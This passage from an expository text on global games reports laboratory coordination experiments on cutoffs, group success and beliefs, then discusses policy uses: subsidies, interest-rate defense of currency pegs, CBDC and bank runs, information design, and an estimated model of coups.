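In every block, 243 of the 260 participants took the risk when the sure payoff was at or below some level and took the sure payoff when it was higher. The level at which a participant switches in the coordination game measures how much the game is worth to them, and their choices in the lottery block measure their attitude to ordinary risk.

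As before, a risk-neutral player with the uniform belief should switch at 15(N − K + 1)/N euros.

| Needed for success | Predicted switching point | Observed average in Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | €11.25 | €10.02 |
| 3 of 7 | €10.71 | €9.36 |
| 4 of 10 | €10.50 | €10.11 |
| 3 of 4 | €7.50 | €7.37 |
| 5 of 7 | €6.43 | €6.92 |
| 7 of 10 | €6.00 | €7.29 |
| 4 of 4 | €3.75 | €5.63 |
| 7 of 7 | €2.14 | €5.12 |
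| 10 of 10 | €1.50 | €4.76 |

*A switching point is the midpoint between the highest sure payoff a participant turned down and the next one on the list. The averages cover the 124 Frankfurt participants who used cutoffs and did not prefer the lottery to a sure €15.*

The prediction is close to what participants did when two thirds of the others had to join. They were somewhat too cautious when one third was enough and far too bold when everyone had to join. They reacted to the project's difficulty, but less than they should have.

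Participants hardly reacted to the size of the group. When everyone must join, a player in a group of ten needs nine others to take the risk, while a player in a group of four needs only three. The average switching points were €4.76 for groups of ten and €5.63 for groups of four, and Heinemann and colleagues found no significant effect of group size when the required share stayed the same.

The match in the middle of the table is partly a coincidence, because the prediction assumes that people don't mind risk. The lottery was worth €10 on average, but the Frankfurt participants in groups of ten switched to the sure payoff when it reached about €8.30. Someone with that much risk aversion and the uniform belief should switch at about €8.90 if four of ten must join, €3.90 if seven must, and €0.50 if all ten must. The observed averages are higher in all three cases, so people were more optimistic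 about each other than the uniform belief implies. Their risk aversion offset some of the effect of this optimism on their choices.

Risk aversion did affect individual choices. Participants who chose the lottery more often also chose to rely on the group more often. In Frankfurt, each additional lottery choice was associated with about half an additional choice to rely on the group in each coordination block.

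Participants in the other two cities took more risk. With groups of seven in Barcelona, the average switching points were about €11.80, €10.70 and €9.40, compared with €9.40, €6.90 and €5.10 in Frankfurt. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that people may expect to coordinate more easily in a more homogeneous group, but the Barcelona sample was small and its participants also took more risk in the lottery.

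### When a group succeeds

From the choices of individuals, Heinemann and colleagues calculated how often a group drawn at random from the same participants would succeed.

| Sure payoff | 4 of 10 needed | 7 of 10 needed | 10 of 10 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.50 | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| €3.00 | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| €4.50 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| €6.00 | 100% | 22% | 0% |
| €7.50 | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| €9.00 | 94% | 0% | 0% |
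| €10.50 | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| €12.00 | 49% | 0% | 0% |

*Chance that a group of ten Frankfurt participants would win the €15 prize*

A small change in members' outside options can thus make a group fail. When seven of ten must join, raising the sure payoff from €4.50 to €6 lowers the share of people who take the risk from about 80 percent to just over half, and the chance of success from 88 to 22 percent. When all ten must join, the group almost never succeeds, even if each member gives up a sure payoff of only €1.50.

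Outcomes are easy to predict when the project is very easy or very hard. Across all three cities, Heinemann and colleagues could predict success or failure with an error rate below 5 percent in 43 percent of the games. In between, the outcome depends on who is playing. When five of seven people must join and the sure payoff is €7.50, the chance of success is 13 percent in Frankfurt, 68 percent in Cologne and 83 percent in Barcelona.

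The uniform belief works better as advice than as a description of what people choose. In a Frankfurt group of ten, a risk-neutral player would have done best by turning down sure payoffs up to €10.50 when four players had to join, up to €4.50 when seven had to, and none when all ten had to. The uniform-belief cutoffs are close to these, at €10.50, €6 and €1.50. Heinemann and colleagues estimate that following them would have given 78 percent of participants in Frankfurt, 65 percent in Barcelona and 88 percent in Cologne a higher expected utility than their own choices did.

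### Too hopeful about hard projects

Comparing the two kinds of block also shows how likely each person thought success was. Someone who chooses the lottery over sure payoffs up to €6, but the coordination game over sure payoffs up to €9, must think the group is more likely to succeed than the lottery is to pay. Heinemann and colleagues assumed a particular form of utility function, estimated each participant's risk aversion from the lottery choices, and compared the implied beliefs with the actual chances of success.

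| Others who must join | Overestimated success | About right | Underestimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 23% | 31% | 46% |
| Two thirds | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| All | 70% | 16% | 14% |

*Participants in Frankfurt*

Heinemann and colleagues write that "most" participants underestimated their chances when a third had to join and overestimated them when two thirds or all had to. Their figures show a clear majority only for the case where all had to join.

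Suppose participants worked out the group's chances of success by first guessing how likely each of the others was to join. For two thirds of them, the guess that fits their choices rises as the project gets harder, although people actually join hard projects less often. Heinemann and colleagues conclude that participants judged the group's chances directly, without building them up from guesses about individuals. Multiplying many probabilities in one's head is hard, which may also be why group size had so little effect.

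These figures come from the 2004 draft. In their 2009 article, Heinemann and colleagues still recommend the uniform-belief cutoff to players and find behavior fairly predictable. They also report that neither the pure nor the mixed equilibria describe what participants did. In a pure equilibrium, everyone makes the same choice. In the mixed one, as in the unstable third equilibrium of the basic model, players take the risk more often when the sure payoff is higher, but participants took it less often when the sure payoff was higher.

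Two global games described the choices well once Heinemann and colleagues estimated the size of the private differences between players instead of assuming it was close to zero. With differences of a realistic size, some people take the risk and others don't at the same sure payoff, as in the experiment.

Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022) point out a weakness of this method in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*. Improving the sure alternative leaves a lottery unchanged, but it changes a coordination game because the other players have the better alternative too. Each line on the list is therefore a different game. A person's switching point gives the value of the game in which they are indifferent, but only an upper or lower bound on the value of each of the others.

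### Raising the sure payoff from 20 to 50

An earlier experiment, reported in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), compared groups in which everyone saw the stakes with groups in which each person had a private signal. The working-paper version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), describes 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona.

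Fifteen people took part in each session. The safe action paid 20 points in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The risky action paid Y points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise, where Y was a random number between 10 and 90. Fewer people were needed when Y was higher, and in most sessions the number was (80 − Y)/4, rounded up. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in the other 12 each person saw a signal that was off by up to 10 points. Participants made ten choices per round for 16 rounds and learned the results after each round.

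The uniform belief also gives a cutoff for this game, which is 44 when the safe action pays 20. At Y = 44, the risky action succeeds if at least nine of the 15 players choose it, so a player with the uniform belief puts the probability of success at 7/15 and expects about 20.5 from the risky action. Just below 44, success requires ten players, so the probability falls to 6/15 and the expected payoff to about 17.6. If the safe action pays 50, the same calculation gives a cutoff of 64.

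| Cutoff for Y or for the signal | Sure payoff 20 | Sure payoff 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the risk whenever the group could gain | 20 | 50 |
| Uniform belief | 44 | 64 |
| Equilibrium with private signals | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Take the risk only if one player is enough | 76 | 76 |
| Observed, everyone sees Y | 37.6 | 53.2 |
| Observed, private signals | 41.8 | 57.0 |

*Cutoffs when success takes (80 − Y)/4 of the 15 players*

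The observed values are averages of the session estimates that Heinemann, in *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, a set of lecture slides, lists for the last four rounds of each half. (The summary in the slides gives 54.0 for private signals and a sure payoff of 50, but the ten sessions average 57.0.)

A higher safe payoff made people more cautious. Raising it by 30 points raised the observed cutoffs by about 15 points, compared with predictions of 20 to 24. In the four sessions where the risky action needed fewer players to succeed, the cutoffs rose by about 26 points, compared with a uniform-belief prediction of 27.

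Participants took the risk more readily than the uniform belief would justify, especially when the safe payoff was 50. At Y = 57, the risky action succeeds if at least six players choose it. Under the uniform belief this has a probability of two thirds, so the risky action is worth only 38 on average. A participant would need to be about 88 percent sure of success to justify giving up a sure 50. The 2002 paper found that a simpler belief fits the sessions with public information, in which each of the other players takes the risk independently with some fixed probability. In a later comparison, Heinemann and colleagues set that fixed probability at two thirds.

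People were more careful with higher stakes in two extra sessions, where Heinemann and colleagues picked one situation from each half and paid €1 for every point earned in it. With a safe payoff of 20, the cutoffs were 46.6 with public information and 56.8 with private signals. Both were well above the usual averages, but each figure comes from a single session.

### Do people need private information?

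Private information made only a small difference in the experiment, although it makes a large one in theory, where players without it need not use cutoffs. More than 90 percent of participants used cutoffs both with and without it. In Heinemann's regression, which controls for the location, the order of the two halves and the payoffs, the cutoff is 3.6 points higher with private signals.

Heinemann and colleagues found speculative attacks equally predictable with public and private information, because the cutoffs varied about as much between sessions in both conditions. Economists had worried that public information might make attacks unpredictable, since it allows several equilibria. People with public information attacked more often and earned more as a result.

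Other experiments have also found that the kind of information matters little, although they disagree about where the cutoff is. Heinemann and colleagues summarize an experiment in which Antonio Cabrales, Rosemarie Nagel and Roc Armenter compared public and private information. Participants in both conditions moved towards the equilibrium for private signals, which was also the most cautious equilibrium in that game.

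Groups playing the basic model's linear game moved the opposite way. In one test, groups of eight played 100 rounds with a safe payoff that changed every round. The risky action paid 100 points if nobody else chose it, 500 if everyone did and a proportional amount in between. Under the uniform belief, players should switch to the safe action when it pays more than 300. Whether signals were public or private, the switching point moved towards 500, the highest safe payoff at which taking the risk together is still worthwhile. In one group, everyone eventually switched at almost exactly that point.

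This is a serious problem for the equilibrium prediction, because the game with private signals has only one equilibrium and the players had 100 rounds to find it. A player with a signal of 450 should choose the safe action if the others use a cutoff of 450, but loses little by taking the risk if they use a higher one. Participants who took risks early and met others who did the same had no reason to change. Groups where more people began cautiously ended up with lower cutoffs.

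History matters in other coordination games too. In experiments by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, described by Heinemann and colleagues, pairs reached the efficient outcome even under unfavorable conditions, but groups of 14 to 16 reached it only if they had already coordinated well in another version of the game. This is one reason the 2003 experiment, which aimed to measure how people play at first, gave participants no feedback.

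People can thus use cutoffs without having a private signal of the payoffs. One explanation is that each person privately knows how much they dislike risk but doesn't know how much the others do. Heinemann and colleagues mention Christian Hellwig's result that uncertainty about other players' risk aversion can lead to the same outcome as noisy signals of the payoffs. The 2009 article includes a global game with this kind of uncertainty.

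Private signals can shift behavior in ways that contradict the theory, as they did in the experiment by Helland and colleagues. However, Kawagoe and Ui's test supported the theory's prediction for signals of unknown accuracy.

### Payoffs that shouldn't matter

If players care only about the difference between the two actions' payoffs, the size of the reward for coordinating should affect their choices only through that difference. David Schmidt and colleagues tested this in 2003. They varied how strongly risk dominance favored one action while holding payoff dominance, the advantage of the better equilibrium, constant, and then did the reverse. Heinemann and colleagues report that behavior changed with risk dominance but not with the level of payoff dominance.

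Later experiments don't fully agree. Take the stag hunt in which a joint stag is worth 10 to each hunter and a hare is worth 6. Now add 1 to both of a hunter's possible payoffs when the other hunts stag, and subtract 1 from both when the other hunts hare. Two stag hunters get 11 each and two hare hunters get 5. A hunter should still hunt stag only if the other does so with a probability above 0.6, since the change doesn't depend on the hunter's own choice. (Hare is no longer strictly safe, because it pays 7 or 5.)

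In a test with ten sets of games, where the games in each set differed only in the size of such a change, behavior varied significantly within five of the sets. In all five, hunting stag was worthwhile only for a player at least 63 percent sure that the other would hunt stag too. Larger changes generally made people more willing to hunt stag. The usual measures, such as risk dominance, are the same for every game in a set, so they can't explain the variation. A larger gain from coordinating may lead players to expect each other to hunt stag. When experimenters asked people for their beliefs in a different set of games, those beliefs accounted for most of the response to payoff dominance as well as for the response to risk dominance.

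This limits how far a laboratory result carries over from one game to another, because two games with the same cutoff in theory can have different cutoffs in practice if the reward for joint success differs. This pattern also fits the finding by Dal Bó and colleagues that neither risk dominance nor payoff dominance reliably predicts choices on its own.

Experimenters still describe players by their personal cutoffs. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) begins with seven stag hunts in which hare guarantees a fixed payoff. Participants get a new random partner each time and no feedback, which keeps their experience in these games from affecting the team experiment that follows. The study's example of consistent play is a person who chooses stag exactly when stag's basin of attraction is larger than some personal minimum.

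### Friends, strangers and the dislike of depending on others

People can also choose differently under the same payoffs depending on who the other player is. Chierchia, Tufano and Coricelli (2017), in *Friends or Strangers?*, asked 78 people to bring a friend to the laboratory. Each participant chose between a sure amount, which ranged from $0 to $15, and $15 if the other player also turned down the sure amount. They made these choices once with the friend and once with a stranger, without feedback.

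With two players, the uniform belief gives a cutoff of $7.50. The estimates by Chierchia and colleagues imply that a typical participant switches to the sure amount at about $6.20 with a stranger and $10.50 with a friend. Each extra dollar in the sure amount lowered the odds of taking the risk by about 31 percent with a stranger and 27 percent with a friend.

Playing with a friend helps because both players have to make the same choice. The same participants also played an *entry game*, in which the $15 went only to a player whose partner took the sure amount. In this game, people took the risk less often with friends than with strangers. Chierchia and colleagues had expected this because friends tend to assume that they think alike, which doesn't help players who need to choose differently.

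The low cutoff with strangers might mean that people expect little of them, or that they dislike having their payoff depend on someone else's decision. Bruttel and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these explanations. Participants stated how much money they would accept instead of taking part in each of four situations with the same possible payoffs: a stag hunt, an entry game, a lottery with known odds and a lottery with unknown odds. The stated amount didn't change the payoffs in the game, which avoids the problem with the lists of sure payoffs.

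The typical participant neither liked nor disliked strategic uncertainty as such. Most were about as pessimistic about getting the better payoff in the stag hunt as in the lottery with unknown odds, but they were optimistic in the entry game. Earlier studies had mixed results. Ben Greiner found that people pay a lot to avoid depending on others, even when they expect the others to treat them well. Asen Ivanov found that 32 percent of participants in another game preferred strategic uncertainty and 22 percent avoided it.

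The pessimism in the stag hunt is consistent with the overconfidence in Heinemann and colleagues' hardest games. Bruttel and colleagues measured how much weight people give to the good outcome compared with a lottery, whereas Heinemann and colleagues compared beliefs with how often groups would have succeeded. People can be wary of relying on one partner and still overestimate the chance that nine others will all take the same risk.

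## Raising or lowering the safe payoff as policy

Governments and central banks can lower the payoff of the safe action by taxing that action, or raise the payoff by introducing a new interest-bearing asset. The cutoff formula gives a first estimate of how far such a policy shifts behavior. The estimate can be wrong when people learn from the policy or when others in the market respond to it.

### How large a subsidy has to be

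In the basic model, the cutoff is s + ½, while the efficient point is s. If an authority pays t to everyone who takes the risky action, the gain from that action rises by t in every state, so the cutoff falls to s + ½ − t. A subsidy of ½ therefore moves the cutoff to the efficient point.

A tax of ½ on the safe action changes choices in the same way as the subsidy. With very accurate signals, the authority pays the subsidy to everyone when θ is above s, but collects the tax from everyone when θ is below s.

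Making the risky action dominant at every state above s would take a subsidy of 1. With a subsidy of ½, a player who takes the risk alone at a state just above s gets about s − ½, which is less than s. Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problem*, explains why ½ is enough. A subsidy makes each player more willing to take the risk, which makes the others more willing too, and so on.

Suppose s = 0.2, the signal errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the subsidy is 0.1. If the others kept their cutoff at 0.7, a player would lower their own only to about 0.685. But the others get the subsidy too and reason the same way, so the cutoff falls to 0.6. The direct incentive accounts for about 15 percent of the change. The rest comes from players expecting the others to lower their cutoffs, so the subsidy has its full effect only if everyone knows about it and knows that the others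 know.

Heijmans proves that for any target state, exactly one set of subsidies makes players switch actions at that state, as long as each payment depends only on the recipient's own action. Each player's subsidy equals their outside option minus their expected payoff from the risky action at the target state under the uniform belief. Identical players therefore get identical subsidies.

In the stag hunt with a stag worth 10 and a hare worth 6, stag is worth 5 under the uniform belief, so paying each hunter slightly more than 1 to hunt stag is enough to make both do so. Earlier theorists assumed that hunters know all the payoffs. Both hunting hare is then still an equilibrium unless a payment removes it, so the authority has to pay one hunter 6 to make stag dominant, and the other then hunts stag without being paid. This costs about three times as much in total and treats identical hunters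 differently.

For a €15 prize that needs seven members of a group of ten, the uniform belief puts the value of joining at €6. If the sure payoff is €9, each member needs €3 to join. The authority could instead attach the payment to the outcome:

- A bonus paid only if the project succeeds has to be €7.50, because a player at the cutoff puts the chance of success at 40 percent.
- A guarantee paid only if the project fails has to be €5, because the same player puts the chance of failure at 60 percent.

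When signals are very accurate, everyone joins and the project succeeds, so the guarantee costs nothing while the bonus costs €7.50 per person. But if players respond less than the theory predicts, the authority has to pay €5 under the guarantee to each person who joined a failed project. Heijmans leaves out payments that depend on what others do, and notes that this restriction matters.

A subsidy can also be too large. The authority usually has to set it before anyone knows the state. If it pays 0.8 instead of 0.5 in the linear game, the cutoff falls to s − 0.3, and players all choose the risky action in some states where playing safe would have produced more. Heijmans therefore recommends moderate subsidies when it is uncertain whether the project is worthwhile.

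The best policy is different when the project is certainly worthwhile but nobody knows how many investors it needs. Heijmans reports that, for this case, Sákovics and Steiner (2012) found that the authority should fully subsidize the investors who matter most for success or have the least reason to invest, and give the rest nothing.

### Interest rates against an attack

In the currency model, pegs weaker than 1 − r fall, so raising the cost of attacking, r, saves some of them as long as speculators learn nothing from the increase. But a central bank that knows how strong its peg is chooses the rate with that in mind, so speculators may learn something from the increase.

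*Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) adds this choice to the model. The central bank observes θ and can raise the rate above its minimum at a cost. If the peg survives, the bank gets θ minus the share of speculators who attacked, and if the peg falls, it gets nothing. Speculators see the rate as well as their private signals.

This game has many equilibria. In one, speculators ignore the rate, so the bank has no reason to raise it. In the others, speculators stop attacking if the rate reaches a certain level, and the bank raises it to that level only when θ is intermediate.

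Lukyanov gives a version that is easy to compute. Raising the rate costs half the square of the increase, and signal errors are spread evenly between −σ and σ. Suppose the minimum rate is 0.2, σ is 0.1, and speculators will hold off if the rate reaches 0.8. Raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.8 costs the bank 0.18.

- If θ is below 0.18, the peg isn't worth the cost. The bank leaves the rate alone and the peg falls.
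- If θ is between 0.18 and 0.335, the bank raises the rate to 0.8 and nobody attacks.
- If θ is above 0.335, the bank leaves the rate alone. At most 18 percent of speculators attack, and the peg survives.

In the equilibrium where speculators ignore the rate, every peg with strength below 0.8 falls. Which pegs fall can therefore differ greatly between identical economies, depending on how speculators interpret a rate increase.

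An increase reveals weakness because a bank with a strong peg wouldn't find one worthwhile. Speculators who see a rate of 0.8 can infer that θ is at most 0.335, so an attack by all of them would succeed and earn each 0.2. They can also infer that the peg will survive if nobody attacks, so attacking and not attacking are both self-fulfilling. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, because the market's expectations determine whether the defense works and therefore whether the bank attempts it.

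They show that there are several equilibria only when the bank's choice acts as a signal and speculators face a coordination problem. With very accurate private signals, there would be a single outcome if the bank faced one large speculator, or if its choice revealed nothing. Several equilibria remain even when each speculator observes the rate with some error.

In *Coordination and Policy Traps*, an earlier version of the paper, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan find that in all the equilibria the bank mounts a costly defense only in a small range of moderate states, and that this range shrinks as speculators' information improves. In the example, lowering σ from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks it from 0.18–0.335 to about 0.18–0.196.

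Lukyanov asks whether policymakers do better when speculators expect a larger rate increase. When signals are accurate, no policymaker does better. Suppose speculators hold off only at a rate of 0.9, which costs the bank 0.245. A bank with a peg of strength 0.2 now lets it fall, and a bank with a peg of strength 0.375, which would have faced no attack before, now has to pay for a defense. Strong policymakers gain from a higher expected rate only if signals are very inaccurate (σ above 2 in this example). In that case, speculators who see no increase attack less.

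Lukyanov also warns of a "signal of fear", such as a heavy police presence that convinces citizens their leader expects to fall. But in the equilibria the paper compares, an increase to the expected level always ends the attack. The harm comes from the cost of the defense and from what speculators infer when there is no increase.

### A defense that speculators can't see

Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026), in *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, show that keeping a policy secret may not restore the simple formula, even though a hidden policy reveals nothing. In their model, a large investor who wants the peg to survive can defend it while small traders decide whether to attack. The traders don't see the defense, but they know it might happen. The investor has only a noisy signal of θ. Defending is worthwhile only at intermediate signals, because the peg looks lost anyway at very low signals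 and safe at high ones.

In the main example, a defense cancels out attacks by 80 percent of traders. Defending costs the defender 0.71 of the value of the peg, and an attack costs a trader 0.919 of the possible gain. A computer-assisted proof shows that there are exactly three equilibria in which all traders use the same cutoff.

| Traders attack below a signal of | Undefended peg falls below | Defended peg falls below | Signals at which the investor defends |
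|---|---|---|---|
| −0.94 | 0.004 | −0.62 | −0.49 to −0.13 |
| −0.56 | 0.044 | −0.44 | −0.24 to −0.16 |
| −0.41 | 0.081 | −0.36 | None |

The last row is the standard result, since 1 − 0.919 is 0.081. In the first row, traders expect a defense and attack only after very bad signals. With fewer attackers, a defense can save the peg over a wider range of states, so it is worth its cost. In the last row that range is narrower, and even at the most favorable signal, the investor sees only about a 68 percent chance that defending would decide whether the peg survives, which is too low to justify a cost of 0.71.

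The three equilibria persist if the numbers change slightly. If the defense cost more than about 0.93, the investor would never use it, and only the standard cutoff would remain. The example depends on an attack that costs nearly as much as it can earn, so it shows that the formula can fail but not how often.

### A better safe asset for depositors

A depositor's outside option depends on what they can do with the money they withdraw. Many central banks are studying a central bank digital currency (CBDC), which is electronic public money that households could hold. If it paid interest, withdrawing from a bank would become more attractive. *Central Bank Digital Currency and Financial Stability* (Ahnert, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) finds that this is only part of the effect.

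In their model, a bank invests its deposits in a project. Each unit invested pays Rθ if the project runs to completion and L if the bank ends it early, where the state θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A depositor who withdraws early gets 1 and can hold it in CBDC at a gross return of ω, so ω = 1.05 means 5 percent interest. A depositor who waits gets D if the bank survives and nothing if it fails.

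A depositor at the cutoff thinks that every share of withdrawals is equally likely. The bank can pay early withdrawals only if their share is below L, so withdrawing is worth ωL. Waiting is worth D times the largest share of withdrawals that the bank can survive, which rises with θ. When signals are very accurate, the two are equal at

θ* = (D/R) × (D − ωL)/(D − ω).

The bank fails when θ is below θ*, so θ* is also the probability of a run. The direct effect of a higher ω, if the bank keeps D the same, is to raise θ*.

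However, the bank has to raise D, because before depositing, people can compare its offer with holding CBDC for both periods, which pays ω². The higher D makes waiting more attractive later. Solving the model with L = 0.9 and R = 15, the values Ahnert and colleagues use in their charts, gives the following results.

| CBDC interest per period | Bank's interest over both periods | Chance of a run | Chance of a run if the bank had not raised its rate |
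|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.7% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| 4.9% | 25.9% | 12.6% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 38.7% | 12.8% | 25.4% |
| 20% | 67.4% | 14.0% | 100% |

As the interest rate on CBDC increases, the probability of a run first falls and then rises, with its lowest point at about 4.9 percent interest. In general, higher CBDC interest makes runs less likely if raising the bank's payment by 1 percent would lower the probability of a run by more than 1 percent.

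The improvement is only about a quarter of a percentage point, and it depends on a very profitable bank, whose project returns 7.5 times the investment on average. The more important result in this example is that, at moderate interest rates, the bank's response cancels nearly all of the direct effect.

The result reverses if banks compete perfectly for deposits. They then already pay so much that they respond weakly to CBDC, and more interest on CBDC always makes runs more likely. *CBDC and financial stability* (Ahnert, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, finds a similar reversal when the bank loses nothing by ending its project early. Depositors then have no reason to panic, and higher deposit rates only make it harder for the bank to stay solvent.

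Policymakers have proposed limits on how much CBDC each person may hold. In the model, a limit works like a lower interest rate, because depositors keep the rest in cash. If CBDC pays 10 percent, letting people hold 49 percent of their money in it lowers the average return to the best level, 4.9 percent. If CBDC pays less than 4.9 percent, a limit raises the risk of runs, because it weakens the pressure on the bank to pay more.

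Another proposal is to cut the interest on CBDC during a crisis. In the model, triggering the cut at a lower level of withdrawals always makes runs less likely. The earlier cut lowers the reward for joining a run but hardly changes what depositors expect beforehand, so the bank still has to offer them good terms. A deeper cut can make runs more likely if it takes effect only when the bank is about to run out of money.

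A digital currency could reduce runs in other ways. Keister and Monnet (2022), in *Central Bank Digital Currency*, argue that banks would fund fewer long-term investments with deposits that people can withdraw at any time, and that flows into the digital currency would help the authorities find weak banks sooner.

### Changing what players know

An authority that knows the state can also change behavior without changing any payoff, by choosing what information players receive. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022), in *Implementation via Information Design Using Global Games*, show how to do this, assuming that players always play the equilibrium the authority likes least.

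Suppose s = 0.2 and θ is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.8 to 1.7. With accurate private signals, players take the risky action only when θ is above 0.7.

1. It announces whether θ is above 0.2. If not, everyone plays safe.
2. If θ is above 0.2, it generates a random number, which is high if θ is above 1.3 and low otherwise. The number reveals nothing else about θ.
3. Each player sees this number with a small private error.

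Players who are sure that the number is high take the risk whatever the others do, because θ is then above 1.2. Players with slightly lower signals suspect that others have seen a high number, so they take the risk too. This reasoning extends down through all the signals because θ averages 0.75 between 0.2 and 1.3, which makes the risky action worth 0.25 under the uniform belief, more than the safe payoff. Everyone therefore takes the risk whenever θ is above 0.2, without the authority paying anything.

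The announcement alone would not be enough, because players who knew only that θ was above 0.2 could still all play safe. The private errors start the chain of reasoning that rules this out.

With information alone, the lowest threshold the authority can reach is the one above which θ averages s + ½. In the example this is −0.3, so an authority that wanted participation for its own sake could lead players to take the risk in states where doing so makes them all worse off. If θ instead had a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the lowest threshold would be about 0.42. The authority could then reach the efficient threshold of 0.2 by adding a subsidy of about 0.17, whereas a subsidy alone would have to be 0.5.

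The method also protects regimes. If attacking costs 0.3 and the regime's strength θ is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.2, the regime falls only when θ is below about 0.24, compared with 0.7 without the method.

The authority has to commit to its announcement rule before it learns the state. The central bank in the model by Angeletos and colleagues can't do this, because it chooses its rate after seeing how strong the peg is. Players also have to understand the rule and follow a long chain of reasoning, and the laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt that they do.

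Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, study cruder communication, in which a regime and an opposition leader shift citizens' signals in opposite directions and citizens take those signals at face value. A regime on the brink of collapse uses no propaganda, because it gains almost nothing by surviving. The opposition leader, who gets a fixed prize if the regime falls, does use counter-propaganda, and uses more of it when the prize is larger, citizens' signals are more accurate, or the cost of attacking is lower.

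### Estimating the model on coups

An authority that could change payoffs, strength or information would want to know how much each matters. Baker and colleagues estimate all three for coups, using the Cline Center's record of coups from 1950 to 2021, which covers about 130 countries. Their data set has 10,764 country-year observations, with a failed coup in 463 and a successful one in 376.

Their method separates the three influences as follows.

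- The *benefit* of a successful coup, measured against staying at home, determines whether anyone attempts one. A better life under the existing regime would show up as a lower benefit.
- The *strength* of the regime determines, together with the benefit, whether an attempt succeeds.
- The *accuracy of information* determines how well participation matches the outcome. Large coups that fail and small coups that succeed suggest inaccurate signals.

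The data don't record how many people took part, so Baker and colleagues count popular coups as large and conspiracies as small. All 198 small coups failed, and 71 of the 82 large ones succeeded. The other 559 fall in between. From these figures they estimate that the errors in people's signals are about as large as the unexplained variation in regime strength. The estimated errors are larger once they account for national characteristics. Both estimates are far from the near-zero errors that most of the theory assumes.

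Higher incomes, faster growth, longer-lasting regimes and more democracy are all associated with lower estimated benefits. The estimated benefits also decline over the years, even after accounting for these factors, which helps to explain why coups have become rarer. It is less clear whether regimes have also become stronger, since only the version without information on the size of coups shows a clear upward trend in strength.

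Baker and colleagues then change one influence at a time, using the 398 coups for which they have enough data.

| Change of one standard deviation | Number of coups | Successful coups |
|---|---|---|
| More democracy | −7% | −6% |
| More "coup-proofing" measures | No change | +16% |
| More reliable information | No change | No clear change |

The surprising result for coup-proofing (arrangements to prevent coups) probably reflects which governments adopt it. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments do so when they already feel threatened. More reliable information mainly reduces the number of large coups that fail, from three to about one.

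Two of these results follow from the method's assumption that people attempt a coup whenever the benefit is positive, however strong the regime is. Under that assumption, changes in strength or information cannot affect the number of attempts. In the theory, by contrast, people are more likely to attack a regime that looks weak. The estimates are associations, and Baker and colleagues do not present them as causal. They are consistent with the idea that better outside options discourage coups, but the data do not directly measure what people gain by staying at home.
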